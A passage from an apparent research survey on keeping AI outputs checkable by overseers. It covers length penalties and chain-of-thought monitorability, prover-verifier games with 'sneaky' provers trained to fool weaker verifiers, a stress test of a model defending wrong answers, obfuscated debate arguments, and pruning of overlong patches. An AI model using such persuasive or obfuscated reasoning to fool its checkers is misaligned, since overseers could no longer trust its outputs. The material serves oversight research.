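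So none of the 30 works reported enough evidence to rule out substitution, but this doesn't show that it happened in all of them. Lamparth and colleagues set their standard after these works appeared, and it is strict. The 30 include the method of Fein and colleagues, described earlier, which three of Lamparth's team helped to develop. That method still improved results for four of the five reward models when it was re-examined.

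### Shortening the reasoning

Reasoning models give developers another reason to penalise length, since long chains of thought are slow and expensive. If a program can check the final answer, developers can apply this penalty only when the answer is right, so that a short wrong answer never scores higher than a long correct one.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a recent model, describes a length penalty. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and a successful attempt loses reward only if it exceeds a reference length by more than a set margin. The deduction grows up to a fixed maximum. According to the report, the penalty improved generalisation and curbed the growth in length.

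*Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists other ways to penalise length, including gradually lowering the token limit during training and adapting the penalty to how often the model solves a problem. Its own method sets the penalty for each part of the reasoning according to what that part does, which comes closer to penalising needless text than applying the same penalty to every token.

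#### Effects on accuracy

Models can often reason in far fewer words without becoming less accurate. In *ExpThink* (2026), the average number of reasoning steps fell from 218 to 81 while accuracy on maths problems rose from 50.3% to 52.3%. Much of the lost text was hesitation and backtracking. "Wait" appeared 86% less often, and "But" 79% less often.

*DLER* (2025) got good results from a simple penalty on attempts that exceed a length limit. Accuracy on competition maths fell when the researchers made only one change to the training algorithm, but recovered fully when they combined that change with several others, and the reasoning was still shorter. So the way developers run the training may cause at least part of the accuracy loss under a length penalty.

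Average accuracy can stay the same even when shortening the reasoning changes which answers are correct. *Entropy-Guided Reasoning Compression* (2025) reports that shortening made some correct answers wrong by removing useful steps, and corrected some wrong answers by removing distracting ones.

A length penalty can also make a model drop reasoning it still needs. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), about a model that predicts search queries, explains that reasoning may be short because the case is obvious or because the model guessed, and long because it is repetitive or because the case needs it. Rewarding an exact length doesn't solve this, since a model can reach that length by repeating itself. When the developers kept a fixed penalty without also checking quality, the model eventually stopped reasoning before it had learned to do the task without it.

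#### What the shorter text leaves out

A model's accuracy is a poor guide to how much a reader can learn from its reasoning. The model may reach the right answer without writing down a step that an overseer would need to see. Even hesitation can be useful, because a "Wait" may mark the step that most needs checking.

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) proposed having a language model rate reasoning for legibility and coverage. Legibility is how easily a person could follow the reasoning, although a model's rating does not test whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to produce the same output.

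Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, used these ratings to measure what a length penalty removes. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, a large open model from OpenAI, on science questions, with eight attempts per question. The penalty applied only if all eight were correct:

*reward = 1 − (length − median length) / (longest length − median length).*

Attempts no longer than the median lost nothing. If the median was 600 tokens and the longest attempt 1,000, an attempt of 800 tokens lost half a point and the longest lost the whole point, leaving it with the same reward as a wrong answer. The table compares the model before training and after 200 steps:

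| | Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | Mixed subjects (MMLU-Pro) | Competition maths (AIME) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median reasoning, in tokens | 881 → 261 | 258 → 89 | 2,646 → 1,255 |
| Accuracy | 50.4% → 44.3% | 78.6% → 75.5% | 77.9% → 58.8% |
| Average coverage, out of 4 | 3.67 → 3.24 | 3.93 → 3.79 | 3.78 → 3.41 |
| Coverage of the worst of four attempts | 3.44 → 2.79 | 3.84 → 3.59 | 3.62 → 3.05 |

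On the science questions, the reasoning became 70% shorter but coverage fell by only 12%. By this measure, most of the missing text was needless, but not all of it. The worst attempts lost the most, which matters to an overseer who sees only one attempt and can't tell whether it is a bad one. Accuracy also fell on all three sets, including by 19 percentage points on competition maths, even though the penalty applied to a question only when every attempt was right.

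Anwar and colleagues then tried to repair the damage with further training that rewarded reasoning for being informative about the output. On the science questions, this recovered 56% of the loss in a combined score for coverage and ease of following, while keeping 80% of the reduction in tokens. But the reasoning also grew from 261 tokens to 384. Halfway through the penalised training, the model's reasoning had been about as long, at 367 tokens, and had scored almost the same (3.62, compared with 3.66 after the repair). On competition maths, the halfway version's reasoning was slightly shorter than the repaired version's and scored higher. Much of the recovery may therefore have come from letting the model write more, and stopping the penalised training earlier would have worked about as well.

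Within this one model, shorter text gave the reader less information. But the rater was also a language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, and it may have rated text higher just for being longer, as some AI judges do.

#### When length is a poor guide

The length of a model's reasoning doesn't always track how much a monitor can learn from it. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that pass their calculations through the same layers several times before writing each token. Changing the number of passes affected how well a monitor could judge the model's behaviour from its reasoning, but these effects did not correlate significantly with changes in the reasoning's length (0.25 and 0.17 across 32 comparisons). But the length hardly changed on most tasks, so this result is only weak evidence about cuts as deep as 70%.

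The way text gets shorter also matters. *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) used an AI judge to compare different ways of shortening reasoning after a model had written it. When individual tokens were deleted, the judge always found that choosing them by meaning left the reasoning more coherent than simply cutting to a target length. A length penalty during training rewards both kinds of shortening equally.

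Frontier models are increasingly able to solve hard problems without visible reasoning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute. In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) link this ability to better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and to some changes in model design. They expect it to make models harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. If such a model wrote three lines of reasoning, a reader couldn't tell from the length whether they were a full account of an easy calculation or a fragment of a hard one.

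### What a length penalty can do for a person checking

In the first section's simple model of review, a length penalty helps when an output is too long for the reviewer to finish reading. Cutting 120 plain lines to 40 raises the chance of catching an error from 40% to 80%, or to 60% if the shorter code is intricate. A penalty can do harm when the reviewer already had time to read everything. If it removed the tests and comments from the 60-line solution, the chance of catching an error would fall from 90% to 80%, or to 60% if it also made the code denser.

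A length penalty also doesn't measure how readable code is. It would favour the one-line version of the shop function over the more readable five-line one. The 384-token limit in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment may have encouraged dense code in the same way.

Lamparth and colleagues used automatic tests and Anwar and colleagues used an AI judge, so neither experiment measured how often people accept wrong outputs after a model is trained with a length penalty. Steyvers and colleagues offer indirect evidence from people. Removing the explanations made readers less confident but not clearly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. However, they varied the text without training the model to be brief, so they didn't test how readers are affected by what a model leaves out when every token is penalised.

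## Training a model to be checked by a weaker one

Developers can reward checkability directly by training a model to write solutions that a weaker model can judge reliably. A length penalty, by contrast, favours short text whether or not anyone can check it. The weaker model stands in for the overseer, who may also be less capable than the model they supervise. When Kirchner and colleagues tried this training, people could judge the trained model's solutions as well as they could judge the starting model's, but the trained model solved fewer problems than one trained only to be correct.

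### A prover and a verifier

The idea comes from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a computer with limited power checks claims made by a much more powerful one that it can't trust. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang et al., 2021) turned this into a way to train neural networks. In its game, the stronger network, the prover, sends a message to the weaker one, the verifier, which then answers a yes-or-no question. The verifier is trained to answer correctly, while the prover is trained to get a "yes" from the verifier even when the correct answer is "no".

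In one demonstration, the verifier had to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the position of the plus, and the verifier learned to look there. If the image had no plus, the prover sent the position of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier rejected it.

A verifier is *complete* if some prover can always convince it to accept when the correct answer is "yes", and *sound* if no prover can ever convince it to accept when the correct answer is "no". A good verifier needs both properties, because one that always accepts is complete and one that always rejects is sound. In the terms used earlier for reviewers, a sound verifier has a false acceptance rate of zero, even against a prover trying to raise it.

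Anil and colleagues proved that the order of play matters. The verifier has to commit to a strategy before it sees the question, and the prover then responds. If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send messages that reveal nothing, because its penalty for a confident "no" is so heavy. They call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the tactic of spreading so much disinformation that nobody can tell what is true.

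In tests of the game on two small algorithmic tasks, verifiers that trained with an untrustworthy prover learned to check its messages, while those that trained with a purely helpful one were easy to deceive. A verifier therefore needs to see convincing wrong answers during training.

### One round of checkability training

Kirchner and colleagues adapted the game to written solutions of grade-school maths problems. Their prover chooses the answer as well as the explanation, and their verifier judges whether the solution is correct. They adapt the same two properties to define checkability. Completeness now means that the prover always writes correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution from any prover of the same kind. Real models can only approximate these properties.

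Each round of training has three steps:

1. The researchers train a small verifier on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions.
2. They train one larger model as the prover, in two roles that depend on the prompt. In the helpful role, it earns reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns reward for solutions that are *wrong* and convince the verifier.
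3. They add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training data, return both models to their starting versions, and begin again.

The verifier gives each solution a score, and its training uses the same Bradley-Terry formula as a reward model's. For a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem, training minimises

*loss = −ln logistic(correct solution's score − incorrect solution's score) + small constant × average squared score.*

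The first term is 0.31 if the correct solution scores 1 point higher and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower. The second term keeps the scores close to zero, since adding 100 points to both solutions would not change the first term.

For the prover, the researchers compare each solution's score with the average for the solutions it wrote to the same problem in the same role:

*reward = +(score − average) if the solution is above average and fits the role,*
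*reward = −(score − average) if it is above average but doesn't fit the role,*
*reward = −1 if it is not above average.*

| Solution | Score compared with average | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.6 above | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Wrong | 0.6 above | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| Correct | 0.3 below | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | 0.3 below | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, the convincing wrong solution here earns more than the unconvincing correct one. This departs from the researchers' own theory, in which any solution that fits the role must earn more than any that doesn't. They also tried a reward that followed the theory more closely, but the verifiers did not become steadily harder to fool. They think the two roles quickly developed different styles under that reward, so a verifier could learn to recognise the style instead of the mistakes.

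The reward has no length term. Extra steps and repetition raise the reward if they raise the verifier's score for a correct solution. The prompt also asked for a detailed solution that explained every step. Checkability training may therefore remove clutter that confuses the verifier, but the reward does not discourage clutter that leaves the verifier's score unchanged.

### Results with people and with models

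Over several rounds, the verifiers became harder to fool. The researchers trained new provers only to attack them, using three different rewards, and these attackers generally needed more training to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. When verifiers were pretrained with about a hundredth of the prover's computation, no attacker trained to be wrong and convincing beat one from after the first round within 8,000 training steps. The researchers tried only a few of the possible attacks, so the results show that the verifiers improved but don't prove that they can't be fooled.

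The helpful prover became more accurate from round to round, and its solutions stayed coherent. The contractors who judged the correctness-only model's solutions also judged these under the same time limit. They judged solutions from the end of training as accurately as the starting model's. Kirchner and colleagues call it surprising that training against a small model also helped people.

The contractors gave 15,983 judgements, and the researchers assigned them solutions at random, so practice or tiredness is unlikely to explain the result. The earlier caveats about excluded problems and overall accuracy still apply.

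The prover still solved fewer problems than the model trained only on correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports about 60% for the prover and 80% for the other model. This gap is the legibility tax, the accuracy lost when a model is trained to be easy to check.

#### Solutions written to deceive

The wrong solutions in the main human study were the helpful prover's own mistakes, and people might find deliberate errors harder to catch. The sneaky prover's early solutions were often nonsense, but later ones could be tidy, with a single error. In one problem, two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, using paint that costs 50 dollars a gallon and covers 400 square feet per gallon. The sneaky prover's solution divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates need four gallons instead of three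 and each pays 100 dollars instead of 75. Every other step follows correctly, and the solution contains little unnecessary text.

The evidence on whether people catch such errors comes from an earlier pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as "potentially flawed". Ten contractors had a minute per solution, and their accuracy on sneaky solutions fell from round to round. But they saw the rounds in order over about a month, so growing tiredness or carelessness could have lowered their accuracy even if the solutions had not become more deceptive. The paper's abstract reports the decline without this warning.

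The training also produces a model that is good at hiding mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using that model's output to train AI critics. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) warn in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that training powerful systems to be persuasive, even if only to other AI systems, could lead to the manipulation of people.

#### The size of the verifier

Checkability training worked similarly for verifiers between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's size, again measured by computation. With a verifier a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable and the solutions became padded and wrong. The correct answer to one problem, about the age of a girl's father, was 45. The solution repeatedly stated a plan to define "some useful concepts" and gave the answer as 385 dollars.

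A verifier the same size as the prover failed differently. It did not become harder to fool in later rounds, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard for people to follow. The researchers suggest that a verifier can be too weak to check anything, or so similar to the prover that the prover can predict its mistakes. They did not tune the training separately for each size, so other settings might have worked.

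This matters for oversight because the small model is only a substitute for a person. Developers would have to choose its size before knowing which size produces text that suits human readers, and a bad choice can lead to text like the padded solution.

#### The need for known answers

The method also needs problems with known answers, because both the verifier's loss and the prover's reward depend on whether the final answer is correct. Developers often lack such answers for open-ended work, where an overseer most needs help. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained on many kinds of checkable problems would also write legibly about other problems, but they trained on only one kind and did not test this.

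### Solving first and rewriting afterwards

Part of the legibility tax may arise because a model uses the same text to solve a problem and to explain the solution, so requiring clear text may interfere with its reasoning. Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model solve the problem without having to write clearly, then training a second model to turn the result into a clear justification.

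Kim and Lee tested this idea. They trained a solver only for correct answers, then left it unchanged and trained a translator to rewrite its solutions in two roles. In the faithful role, the translator had to keep the solver's answer and convince a small verifier. In the sneaky role, it had to convince the verifier of a wrong answer, and it was given the correct answer so that it could avoid giving it. The solver and translator started from Llama-2-7b-chat, an old and weak model, and the verifier started from a smaller Qwen model.

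| Model | Accuracy on grade-school maths |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver, trained only for correct answers | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| One model in the ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator preserved nearly all of the solver's accuracy. The comparison with the ordinary game is less informative because the solver could reason at length before the translator wrote anything, while the single model had to write its final solution immediately. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this difference could be another main cause of the gap. If so, letting the single model reason first might also have reduced the tax.

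#### What the rewrite keeps

Kim and Lee report that the rewrites were 99.8% faithful, but this figure measures only whether the final answer matched the solver's. The translator could easily copy that answer because its instructions included it. The figure doesn't measure whether the rewrite kept the solver's reasoning or whether its steps support the answer.

In one example, a library lends 42 books on one day and three times as many the next, and the problem is to find the total. The solver calculates 3 × 42 = 126, adds 42 and answers 168. Before training, the translator's version is long-winded but includes both calculations. After eight rounds of training, its version is much shorter, but it gives only the 42, the 126 and the answer of 168, without showing the addition.

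The sneaky translator's final version contains the same two steps but gives 126 as the answer. A reader of either version has to notice that the question asks for a total and then do the addition. In the faithful version, training removed needless text along with a step useful for checking. This is only one example, and Kim and Lee did not test the rewrites on people. They did observe that the outputs generally became shorter and more structured.

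Rewriting is riskier when the solver is wrong, which happened 43% of the time. The faithful translator must still keep the wrong answer, and the reward does not encourage it to expose the mistake. Rewrites that the verifier rates below average lose more reward than those it rates above average, though both lose some. An overseer could therefore receive a neat justification for an answer that came from muddled reasoning.

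A justification written after the model has reached its answer can still be useful, because a proof is valid if its steps hold, however its author found it. But an overseer who wants to know *why* a model gave an answer, for example to look for signs of bad intent, would need the original reasoning.

### Tests on code and harder problems

Hammond and Adam-Day tested related games on code. They took two human solutions to each programming problem and had a model insert a subtle bug into one, typically by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o acted as the prover and the weaker GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, which had to decide whether a program was correct. In the best versions, the verifier could exchange several messages with one or two provers. After training, its accuracy was around 11% higher than that of a verifier trained to work alone.

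Some of that gain probably arose because the lone verifier was poorly trained. When the researchers changed the training method to stop verifiers from rejecting too many programs, the lone verifier became much more accurate, but accuracy in the games changed little overall. The provers did not write the programs, so the experiment tested whether discussion helps a weaker model check code, not whether training makes code easier to read.

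*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a stress test on harder science questions that involved no special training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the right answer but had to defend a wrong one to the smaller Haiku 4.5 for up to 12 rounds. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 attempts (6.1%). When Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 18 of 198 (9.1%). The attacks on Kirchner and colleagues' early verifiers suggest that a prover trained to fool Haiku might do better.

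#### Taking turns with a weaker model

Another approach drops the verifier and requires a weaker model to help with the solution. *Tandem Training for Language Models* (2025) introduced this approach, and Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied it to competition maths in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They started with two copies of a 4-billion-parameter model, a "junior" that stayed fixed and a "senior" that learned. The two wrote each solution together, with a coin flip before each word to decide which model wrote it. The senior earned reward only if the final answer was right, so it had to write in a way that let the junior continue.

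The researchers switched between the models at word boundaries because longer turns could have let the senior avoid giving up control. If they had switched at the end of each sentence, for instance, the senior could have learned not to end its sentences.

Jiao and colleagues later had the models take turns writing whole steps, and compared the pair's score with the senior's score when it worked alone. The score was the chance of at least one right answer in four attempts. A senior trained in the ordinary way kept 94.3% of its solo score, and one trained in tandem kept 99.8%. The two seniors did about equally well alone, so the tandem-trained one gained this compatibility with little or no loss of accuracy.

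Continuing a solution is different from checking it. Jiao and colleagues point out that the junior may succeed by correcting the senior or by working out part of the answer independently. Tandem training also has no sneaky role, so the junior never has to resist a persuasive wrong solution. Some evidence suggests that the two skills are related. Roytburg and colleagues found that when weaker models could make better use of a model's reasoning, weak monitors also tended to be better at verifying it in maths and logic, though less so where the reasoning depended on facts.

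All of these experiments measure checkability, not legibility to people.

### Wrong arguments with a flaw nobody can find

The wrong solutions discussed so far had flaws that a good enough checker could find. Some arguments are harder to check, as researchers discovered while studying *debate*, in which two AIs argue over an answer and a person judges. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large patch. One AI writes the code, and the other claims that a function in it returns the wrong value. The first traces the function step by step, and the second disputes one step, a call to an outside library. To settle the dispute, the judge only has to check which version of the library is in use.

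Debate between two AIs depends on the second AI knowing where to object. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument that both sides know is wrong, but neither can say which step is false. They call this an obfuscated argument.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test can prove that it is the product of smaller primes without finding them. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it has no such factors, and supports this with two statements:

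- It has no prime factor smaller than X.
- It has no prime factor larger than X (apart from itself).

At least one statement must be false. But if the honest debater could reliably identify a false one for any X, they could use that ability to find X's factors, which is far harder than proving that the factors exist. Meanwhile, the dishonest debater can claim that the honest debater's proof also has a mistake somewhere.

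Barnes and Christiano consider this example too simple to be a real threat, since a judge might learn to distrust arguments of this form. Debates between people about physics problems worried them more. They could build obfuscated arguments for every question they had been studying, and found no easy way to tell these from honest arguments, which can also be long and can also fail if a single step is wrong.

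Spot checks don't solve this. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of picking the false one. In the other 98% of cases, the judge can't tell the argument from an honest one. The bug in the long shop program was much easier to catch, because a reader who reached the faulty line could compare it with the shop's rule.

Obfuscated arguments would also put soundness and completeness, the two properties of a good verifier, in conflict. A verifier could become sound by rejecting every long argument it can't fully check, but it would then be incomplete because it would reject correct ones too.

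A debater could instead write out everything a person needs to check every step, as in an earlier form of debate, also by Brown-Cohen and colleagues. However, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the written-out argument can be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own calculation is short.

#### Making the prover show where the doubt is wrong

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose prover-estimator debate, which changes who has to find the flaw. The prover splits its claim into smaller ones, and the estimator only has to say how likely each is to be true, without identifying a false one. The prover then picks a probability it considers wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. If neither side can find the flaw, the prover can't show that the estimator's doubts are unreasonable, and the estimator wins.

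Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without using much more computing power than the prover. An earlier version of their main theorem contained an error, which three of them found and corrected. The guarantees are mathematical and rest on assumptions about the debaters, so they don't show that real models would learn to play this way.

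The protocol also rejects some correct arguments. An honest prover is sure to win only if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't greatly affect the conclusion. Suppose an argument has 100 independent steps and fails if any of them is false. If each step is 99.9% likely to be true, the conclusion is about 90% likely, but at 99% per step it is only about 37% likely. A person can rarely tell 99.9% from 99%, so the argument is unstable.

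Suppose a conclusion has three independent pieces of evidence, any one of which would be enough. If each is 90% likely to be sound, the conclusion is 99.9% likely, and at 85% each it is still 99.7% likely. Brown-Cohen and colleagues make a similar point about code, where a prover can submit enough tests that together are good evidence for a patch, even if the estimator has limited confidence in each one.

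Under these rules, extra length would hurt a prover when it adds steps that all have to be true, but not when it adds independent support. Long mathematical proofs usually have many such steps, so they would do badly if people had to estimate how likely each step was to be true. A proof assistant avoids this problem for formal proofs by checking every step.

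## Cutting solutions down to what is needed

Developers can also reduce needless complexity directly, by telling a model to change only what the task requires, rewarding small changes in training, or deleting the excess afterwards. These methods shrink code, often without lowering its success rate, though deletion can remove code that the program needs. Deletion is safer for formal proofs because Lean rechecks the result. Researchers have measured the size and test results of the reduced versions and people's opinions of them, but not whether people catch more errors in them.

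### Asking for small changes

Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, broke 400 short Python functions by making one or two small changes to each, then asked models to fix them. Undoing those changes is a known minimal repair, so they could measure how much more of each function a model changed than it needed to. For one function that needed a one-line fix, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60.

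Across 50 model configurations, adding a request to "keep as much of the original code as possible" cut the average excess from about 20% of the function to 13%. The repairs also added 27% less Cognitive Complexity, and the share that passed the tests rose by 2.3 percentage points.

Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *Refine After Generation*, found no such benefit when they compared 28 systems on SWE-bench Verified. Systems explicitly instructed to keep changes small produced successful patches with 209% more changed lines than the developers' patches, compared with 191% more for systems without that instruction. But these systems differed in many other ways, while Zhu and colleagues tested the same models with both prompts. Instructions probably do help with small repairs, but other design choices may matter more on larger tasks. Systems that revised their patches repeatedly changed 406%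 more lines than the developers did, compared with 96% more for the other systems.

Anthropic's *Anti-Overengineering Prompt*, which it gave developers for Claude Opus 4.5, tells the model not to add features or tidy surrounding code beyond the request. It also rules out error handling for situations that can't happen, and limits validation to places where data enters from outside, such as user input. This is sensible, but the model has to know which situations can't happen. More recently, *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that Anthropic could delete many of its earlier prompt constraints and rely on the model's judgement.

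### Rewarding small changes

Training a model only to produce correct repairs can make its edits larger. *QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without a penalty for large edits. A repair counted as minimal if it changed no more than the reference repair did.

| | Python: correct | Python: correct and minimal | Verilog: correct | Verilog: correct and minimal |
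|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 86% | 61% | 57% | 37% |
| Reward for correctness only | 90% | 47% | 68% | 8% |
| Reward for correctness and small edits | 91% | 82% | 69% | 68% |

The model made several attempts at each repair. A wrong attempt earned nothing, and a correct one earned

*reward = 1 − β × logistic((edit size − average edit size) / standard deviation),*

where the average and standard deviation cover the correct attempts at the same repair, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty applied only when enough of the attempts were correct, so the model was not pushed to shrink its edits before it could fix the bug. The Verilog results may flatter the method, because the training and test programs came from the same dataset.

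Zhu and colleagues used a harsher reward. A failed repair scored −0.2, and a successful one scored 0.1 minus its excess, so a working repair that changed over 30 percentage points more of the function than necessary scored below a broken one. On kinds of bugs not in the training data, the model trained with this reward fixed 78% with an average excess of 5%, while a model rewarded only for correctness fixed 74% with an excess of 19%. On real Java bugs, edits shrank from 52 tokens to 35 and the success rate barely changed, from 7.4% to 7.0%, though a model that fixes so few bugs is a weak test.

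Other ways of training had mixed results. A model trained to imitate minimal repairs fixed 93% of bugs of the kinds it had seen, but only 46% of bugs of new kinds. Adding Cognitive Complexity to the reward led to more added complexity than rewarding correctness alone. Zhu and colleagues suspect the measure is too coarse for small repairs. *PAFT* (2026) had more success with imitation by explicitly training its model to preserve existing code. On real Java bugs, the model fixed 10.1% with an average edit distance of 81, while prompting fixed 8.3% with an average edit distance of 149.

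Experienced programmers seem to prefer smaller edits. Three of them compared 100 pairs of repairs in a study by Zhu and colleagues. In 95% of the pairs with a clear preference, the majority found the repair with less excess easier to review. But every repair passed its tests, so the programmers were not looking for errors.

### Deleting a block and running the tests

Developers can also leave the model alone and trim its patch afterwards. Suppose the shop starts to accept gift vouchers, and an agent changes a correct version of the pricing function:

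```diff
-def total(prices):
+def total(prices, voucher=0):
     due = sum(prices)
     if due < 50:
         due = due + 5
+    if voucher == 0:
+        return due
+    if voucher > due:
+        return 0
+    due = due - voucher
     return due
```

There are two tests. Items of 20 and 30 euros with no voucher should cost 50 euros, and items of 20 and 10 euros with a 10-euro voucher should cost 25. A pruning tool deletes one block at a time, runs both tests, and keeps the deletion if they pass:

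| Deleted block | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| `if voucher == 0` and its `return` | Both tests pass | Leave it out |
| `if voucher > due` and its `return` | Both tests pass | Leave it out |
| `due = due - voucher` | Second test gives 35 instead of 25 | Put it back |
| The new `voucher` input | Second test crashes | Put it back |

The first deletion is right, because subtracting a voucher of zero changes nothing. The second removes a safeguard. If a customer uses a 40-euro voucher on an order that costs 35, the function now returns −5, and the shop owes the customer money. The pruned patch is shorter, but a reviewer has to notice that something is missing. A third test, with a voucher larger than the order total, would have caught the second deletion.

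Anthropic's *claude 4 best practices* tells models that tests are there "to verify correctness, not to define the solution". Pruning a solution to what passes the tests makes the tests define it, so pruning is only as reliable as the tests.

#### Self-audit and pruning compared

Developers don't have a benchmark's hidden tests in everyday work, so Goel and colleagues tried methods that don't need them. In a self-audit, the model that wrote a patch, or a closely related model, had to justify every block and remove any it couldn't justify. In pruning, a tool deleted blocks as in the voucher example, using the agent's own tests either alone or with the project's existing tests. The researchers counted a block as needed if the hidden tests failed without it or if it changed behaviour in the same way as the developer's patch.

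| | Self-audit | Pruning with the agent's tests | Pruning with the agent's and existing tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches covered | 6,345 | 2,495 | 2,495 |
| Share of deleted code that was unneeded | 66% | 40% | 46% |
| Share of all unneeded code deleted | 36% | 67% | 67% |
| Patches that still passed afterwards | 98% | 87% | 89% |

Pruning with both sets of tests found nearly twice as much of the unneeded code as self-audit, but more than half of what it deleted was needed. In most of these mistakes, as in the voucher example, it deleted code that handled a case no available test covered. The comparison is not exact, because pruning was possible for only about a third of the patches. The others had no separate test command the tool could run, or their tests did not pass reliably.

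The agent's tests can also keep unrequested code from being removed. If an agent adds a feature nobody asked for and a test for it, deleting the feature makes the test fail. In a simulation covering nearly all the patches, the agents' tests prevented the removal of 23% of the unneeded code.

A model's judgement can catch differences that tests miss. Among blocks that weren't needed to pass the hidden tests, the self-audits dropped 41% of those that made changes absent from the developer's patch, but only 15% of those that behaved like the patch. Deleting only the blocks that both self-audit and pruning marked for removal was about as precise as self-audit alone (68%), but found just 27% of the unneeded code. Stopping the agent as soon as its own tests passed removed only 2% of the code blocks.

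Goel and colleagues plan to have people label 80 blocks of code as required or excessive. That would test whether reviewers agree with the deletions, but not whether they catch more bugs afterwards.

#### Training a second model to trim patches

Luo and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model to shorten other systems' patches. For many of the training examples, they had a stronger model inflate developers' concise patches and trained the smaller model to recover the originals. They also included patches that were already concise, so that the model would learn to leave some patches unchanged.

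Across four systems, the average patch went from changing 242% more lines than the developer's patch to changing 4% more, and the number of solved tasks usually held steady or rose. It could rise because the second model sometimes repaired a faulty patch. Asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 to shorten the same patches reduced the number of solved tasks by 29 to 44 per system.

"Solved" again means that a patch passed the benchmark's tests, and the version without the voucher safeguard could also pass them. The trimmed patches added 40% fewer net lines than the developers' patches, so some may have lost safeguards that the developers included. The size figures also count test files, so some of the reduction may come from removing tests that a reviewer would have wanted.

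### Shortening formal proofs

Tests can miss the removal of a safeguard, but Lean rejects a proof that lacks a necessary step. Developers can therefore shorten proofs aggressively without making the theorem less certain, as long as its statement stays the same.

In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to shorten Lean proofs. Software first removes steps that have no effect. The model then generates many shorter proofs, Lean checks them, and the shortest valid one becomes the starting point for the next round. In one of their training methods, the reward for a valid proof was the fraction of the length it removed, and invalid proofs received no reward.

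Eight rounds of shortening cut AI-written proofs from an average of 334 tokens to 75 on the miniF2F benchmark, and from 1,468 to 811 on the harder PutnamBench. The average reduction per proof was 87% on miniF2F and 57% on PutnamBench. Most of the shortened proofs also ran faster, but some became much slower because the model had replaced an efficient argument with a shorter one that tried every case. Later tools, such as those in *Lean Refactor* (2026) and *Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen* (2026), are also designed to produce proofs that work with several versions of Lean.

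#### Whether shorter proofs are easier to read

Gu and colleagues argue that very long proofs are hard for people to understand, but their experiments measured length and speed, not whether people understood the proofs. Handing the work to a powerful automatic tool can shorten a proof, but it may hide the idea a reader wants to see.

*Proof-Refactor* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reorganised AI-written proofs around reusable intermediate results instead of trying to make them short. On 12 long competition proofs, this method cut fewer words than a standard AI refactoring tool (5% against 8%), but an AI judge rated its versions more readable (4.26 against 3.99). When people reviewed 28 problems using the same criteria, they picked the same winner as the judge 75% of the time. The evidence that structure matters more than length is modest, since it rests mainly on a model's ratings.

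The order of steps matters too. Lindsay, Kaliszyk and Rizkallah (2026), in *Optimising Metamath Proofs for Human Working Memory*, rearranged proofs without changing their length. Metamath is a proof assistant that often states a result long before using it, in one case 47 steps before. The researchers count how many results a reader has to keep in mind after each step, and add up the counts. Suppose B implies C, and A and C together imply D:

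| Order of steps | Results to keep in mind after each step | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 1, 2, 2, 1 | 6 |
| B, C, A, D | 1, 1, 2, 1 | 5 |

The second order is easier by this measure because the reader doesn't have to remember A while working out C. This fits Baum and colleagues' finding that reviewers with better working memory caught more of the defects that involved several parts of the code. But the total is only a proxy for mental effort.

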